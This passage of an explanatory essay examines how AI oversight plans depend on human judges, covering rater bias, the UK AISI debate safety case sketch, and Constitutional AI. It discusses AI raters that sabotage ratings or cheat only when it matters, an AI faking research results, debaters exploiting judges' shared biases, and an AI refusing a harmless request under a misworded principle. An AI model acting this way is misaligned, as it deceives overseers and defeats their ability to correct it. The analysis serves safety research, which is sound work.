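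Shah and colleagues also expect human raters to be biased. For example, reward models tend to favour long answers. Long answers are often more informative, but tired raters may also assume that longer is better, and training then exploits that assumption. They suggest either avoiding situations in which people are badly biased or modelling the bias and correcting for it.

To correct for raters' bias toward longer answers, someone first has to find pairs of answers that really are equally good and measure how often raters choose the longer one. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If they choose a particular long answer over a short one 70% of the time, the odds are 2.33 to 1. Dividing by 1.5 gives 1.56 to 1, so without the bias they would choose the long answer about 61% of the time. Shah and colleagues warn that new biases may become important as rating gets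 harder, and a correction for the old ones wouldn't cover them.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed in a 2019 paper, cited by Shah and colleagues, that debate only improves judges who already have some minimum level of ability. Only experiments with people can establish whether human judges have it. Shah and colleagues' plan keeps people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, but leaves open what form this should take.

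*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises another Google DeepMind document for similar vagueness. The document is a safety case, in which a developer sets out why a system is safe for a particular use and backs each claim with evidence. The reviewers say it does not adequately specify what human oversight would consist of in practice. They also doubt that overseeing AI systems is much like overseeing employees, because AI systems work faster, are more likely to share the same faults, and may produce more than people can review.

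### If AI raters became better at everything measurable

Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, argue for keeping people involved because people and AI make different errors, only people can confirm whether an AI acts on human values, and AI raters might learn to sabotage the ratings. A useful test of these reasons is the extreme case in which AI raters outperform people on every task that anyone can score.

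The more accurate the AI is, the less people can add by making different errors. Shi and colleagues show that someone who always chose correctly between a person's answer and an AI's would beat the better of the two by the share of items only the person gets right or the share only the AI gets right, whichever is smaller. The share only the person gets right can't exceed the AI's error rate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, people can add at most one percentage point, and only if someone finds the items that need correcting.

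A small average gain could still matter, because training teaches a system to exploit its rater's weaknesses. Jain and colleagues suggest that a person and an AI together may be harder to exploit than either alone. Shi and colleagues' data offer some support for this, because people's errors overlapped less with a model's than the two models' errors did with each other. But neither team trained a system against such a pair.

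Some tasks also have no established correct answers to score raters against. Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as a possible example, and expect experts' verdicts to become harder to collect as AI improves. Even if AI raters scored higher on everything measurable, that wouldn't show they were better at these tasks.

Judgments about human values are harder to hand over to AI. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. When Bridgers and colleagues made the same argument about values on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter objected that people answer the same question differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. Bridgers agreed that "accuracy" was a misleading word. She replied that people can be wrong about what their values imply, but that an action can't be in line with human values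 if nobody would endorse it, even under the best conditions for judging it.

The commenter agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but disagreed that they must keep providing it in person. The commenter argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict and use it as feedback without the committee having to meet. The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

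Developers would still have to keep testing such predictions against people's actual verdicts, because values change. Good predictions could therefore greatly reduce how often people need to judge, but not to zero. They also don't settle who has the authority to decide. An accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election, because voters have a right to choose. People who want AI systems to answer to them because they have a right to decide would still want to make the decision themselves, however well an AI could predict it.

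Higher accuracy on tests would not rule out sabotage, because an AI rater that cheated only when it mattered would still do very well on every test. Jain and colleagues concede that people can scheme too, but point out that societies have much more experience of deciding which people to trust and guarding against the bad ones. They don't want people to fully trust AI raters without better ways to monitor them. A reliable method of inspecting a model's reasoning would therefore weaken their case against full trust.

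A person who can't recognise sabotage offers little protection against it. On Shi and colleagues' deception dataset, raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than unaided raters.

### The step that rests on human judges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked out in more detail where a plan depends on human judgement. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a company using an AI that is slightly better than people at AI research. One copy discusses ideas with the company's researchers but can't run code. Another spends about 12 hours in an offline data centre doing one or two weeks' worth of human research, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

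The company trains the AI through debates, and keeps training it on debates about its work while it is in use. To argue that the AI is safe, the company has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the AI close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training stops this share from growing much while the AI is in use.
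4. An AI with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on human judgement. The company can't compare the AI's answers with correct ones, because it needs debate for questions that people can't answer. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would take far too long to run. In it, debaters make every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge rules on every line of argument, whereas a real debate follows only one. If real debates reach nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and the full procedure gives true answers, then the AI's answers are mostly true.

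The full procedure can give true answers only if its judges are reliable. Buhl and colleagues divide this condition into two parts. People must make only limited systematic errors, and the AI model that simulates their judgement must copy it accurately. Because the model can act as judge, people don't have to decide every debate and mainly contribute the judgements it imitates.

As in the original debate proposal, judges' systematic errors do far more harm than occasional slips. Buhl and colleagues propose measuring systematic error in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well in mathematics may do worse on questions without known answers. For those questions, researchers can only check whether the verdicts look reasonable or show familiar biases. Buhl and colleagues don't know how small the systematic error has to be, and they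 expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

Their scenario avoids some of the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgements, where moral and emotional biases are probably stronger. To reduce the remaining errors, they suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to systematically misjudge. Blocking claims would need a safeguard, since a dishonest debater might block an inconvenient true claim.

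Even careful judges could miss a debater using a word in different senses in different lines of argument. Each judge sees only the end of one line, and each line would look valid on its own. Some forms of debate punish such inconsistency, but the one Buhl and colleagues have in mind does not, and they hope later versions will.

The fourth claim depends heavily on the error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging a piece of research takes some minimum number of bad actions, and that each error does as much harm as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a run consists of 1,000 actions and sabotage takes ten bad ones. If 0.1% of actions are bad, independently of each other, the chance of ten or more in one run is below one in a million. If 1% are bad, it is about 54%. A bias that judges share could raise the error rate from 0.1% to 1%. An AI trying to sabotage the research would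 also look for places where judges fail, rather than spread its errors at random.

Repeating the check also helps less when the judges share a bias. The company would have another copy of the AI debate the finished paper several times, and use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing each debate, it would have a one-in-100,000 chance of passing five in a row. But a paper that exploited a consistent mistake by the judges might pass all five as easily as one.

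*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends this concern to AI-generated alignment research. Training concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and the mistakes may look unlike human ones. People might also combine correct pieces of research into an overconfident assessment of safety. This could happen in a safety case, so its readers have to judge both whether each claim holds and whether the claims together support the conclusion.

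Buhl and colleagues don't consider their argument strong with current techniques. It also covers only the copy in the data centre. The copy that advises researchers needs a separate argument, which would have to address manipulation, misleading advice and the possibility that researchers perform worse because they rely on it too much. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases, lists their sketch among work on alignment safety cases, none of which had gone through formal peer review.

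### Later work at the institute on human error

In 2026, AISI staff took up human judgement as a research problem in its own right. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, attributes the difficulty of supervising AI agents to their speed, scale, opacity and the unintuitive ways they fail. Its co-authors include Marie Buhl and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the debate sketch. Voudouris and others also wrote *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* with psychologists from Harvard and Edinburgh.

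AISI asks on its Alignment Project website whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to judgements that raters are confident in. This would help if confident raters were usually right, but it would reinforce mistakes that most raters feel sure about. Bowman and colleagues' participants were sometimes wrong even when their combined vote reached maximum confidence.

Shi and colleagues tested the kind of help that Buhl and colleagues hope will improve human input, and found that assisted raters corrected fewer of the models' errors than unassisted raters did. They conclude that assistance should make errors easier to detect without causing raters to miss corrections they would have made alone. For answers that people couldn't produce themselves, they suggest that AI systems generate evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can verify.

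### Writing the rules instead of judging the outputs

Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, that he thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to combine scalable oversight with a lot of monitoring and some form of character training. Character training shapes a model's values and manner, for example through written principles.

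Researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model criticises its own replies according to the principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revised replies. Next, an AI uses the principles to choose the better reply in each of many pairs, and developers use its choices for reinforcement learning. People no longer have to compare these replies, but as Jain and colleagues point out, they still have to write the principles.

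Writing a principle for an AI to apply takes a different skill from comparing replies, because the writer has to anticipate cases where the principle would give the wrong result. Suppose a principle tells the AI to prefer whichever reply gives less help with breaking into a building, and a user has lost the key to their own shed. A human rater comparing two replies would probably see that the helpful one was better, but an AI following the principle would choose the refusal. A rater who misjudges this case mislabels one pair of replies, whereas a principle that goes wrong in 2% of 100,000 comparisons produces 2,000 wrong labels, all for the same reason.

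Someone also has to check how the AI applies the principles, even when they are well written. Lean applies a formal statement exactly as written, but a language model has to interpret its principles. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to verify that a constitution is correct and that the AI has followed it, and propose more AI assistance, such as debate. When a reviewer finds a bad choice, they have to work out what caused it. If the principle didn't mention owners, somebody should rewrite it, but if it did and the AI ignored the exception, rewriting may not help.

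In later work, AI also does part of the writing. Jain and colleagues cite ConstitutionMaker, a 2024 tool that turns people's feedback on a model's replies into principles. Bridgers and colleagues sketch a longer process in which carefully chosen and trained people deliberate over a series of questions. An AI uses their answers to draft a constitution and shows what it would do in different scenarios. When people disagree with the draft, they may discover a value the AI missed or an exception they forgot to mention. The AI revises the draft and can challenge criticisms that contradict what people said earlier.

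Scenarios let people judge some particular cases again, which is easier than foreseeing every exception. But if the AI chooses the scenarios, it influences which exceptions people notice. The forum commenter was sceptical for a related reason, arguing that people's conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read or how someone frames an argument. A group could reduce the AI's influence by writing some of its own scenarios before seeing the draft.

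### What each plan asks of the evaluator

| Plan | Checking claims | Noticing omissions | Understanding the task | Distrusting the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 plan | People, with AI help | Mostly AI critics | Hardly discussed | Warns that assistants may amplify biases |
| Google DeepMind's plan | People judge the flaws that AI points out | AI, through critiques and debate | People, who must know the original intent | Names over-reliance as a risk but sets no test |
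| AISI's debate sketch | People, then a model that imitates them | The opposing debater | People set the questions, and value judgements are excluded | Leaves over-reliance on the advising copy to a separate argument |
| Constitutional AI | AI applies the principles, and people need to check samples | People must notice missing principles | People, when they write the principles | People must decide how often to recheck the AI's choices |

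The first three plans rely on AI to find most of the flaws that a person would overlook. Under Constitutional AI, the flaw can be a missing principle, which is harder to spot because the person isn't looking at a particular output. Only the debate sketch explicitly makes safety depend on limiting people's systematic error, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know what that limit should be. Google DeepMind also hasn't established the minimum ability its judges need, so a developer following either plan couldn't yet test whether its evaluators were good enough.
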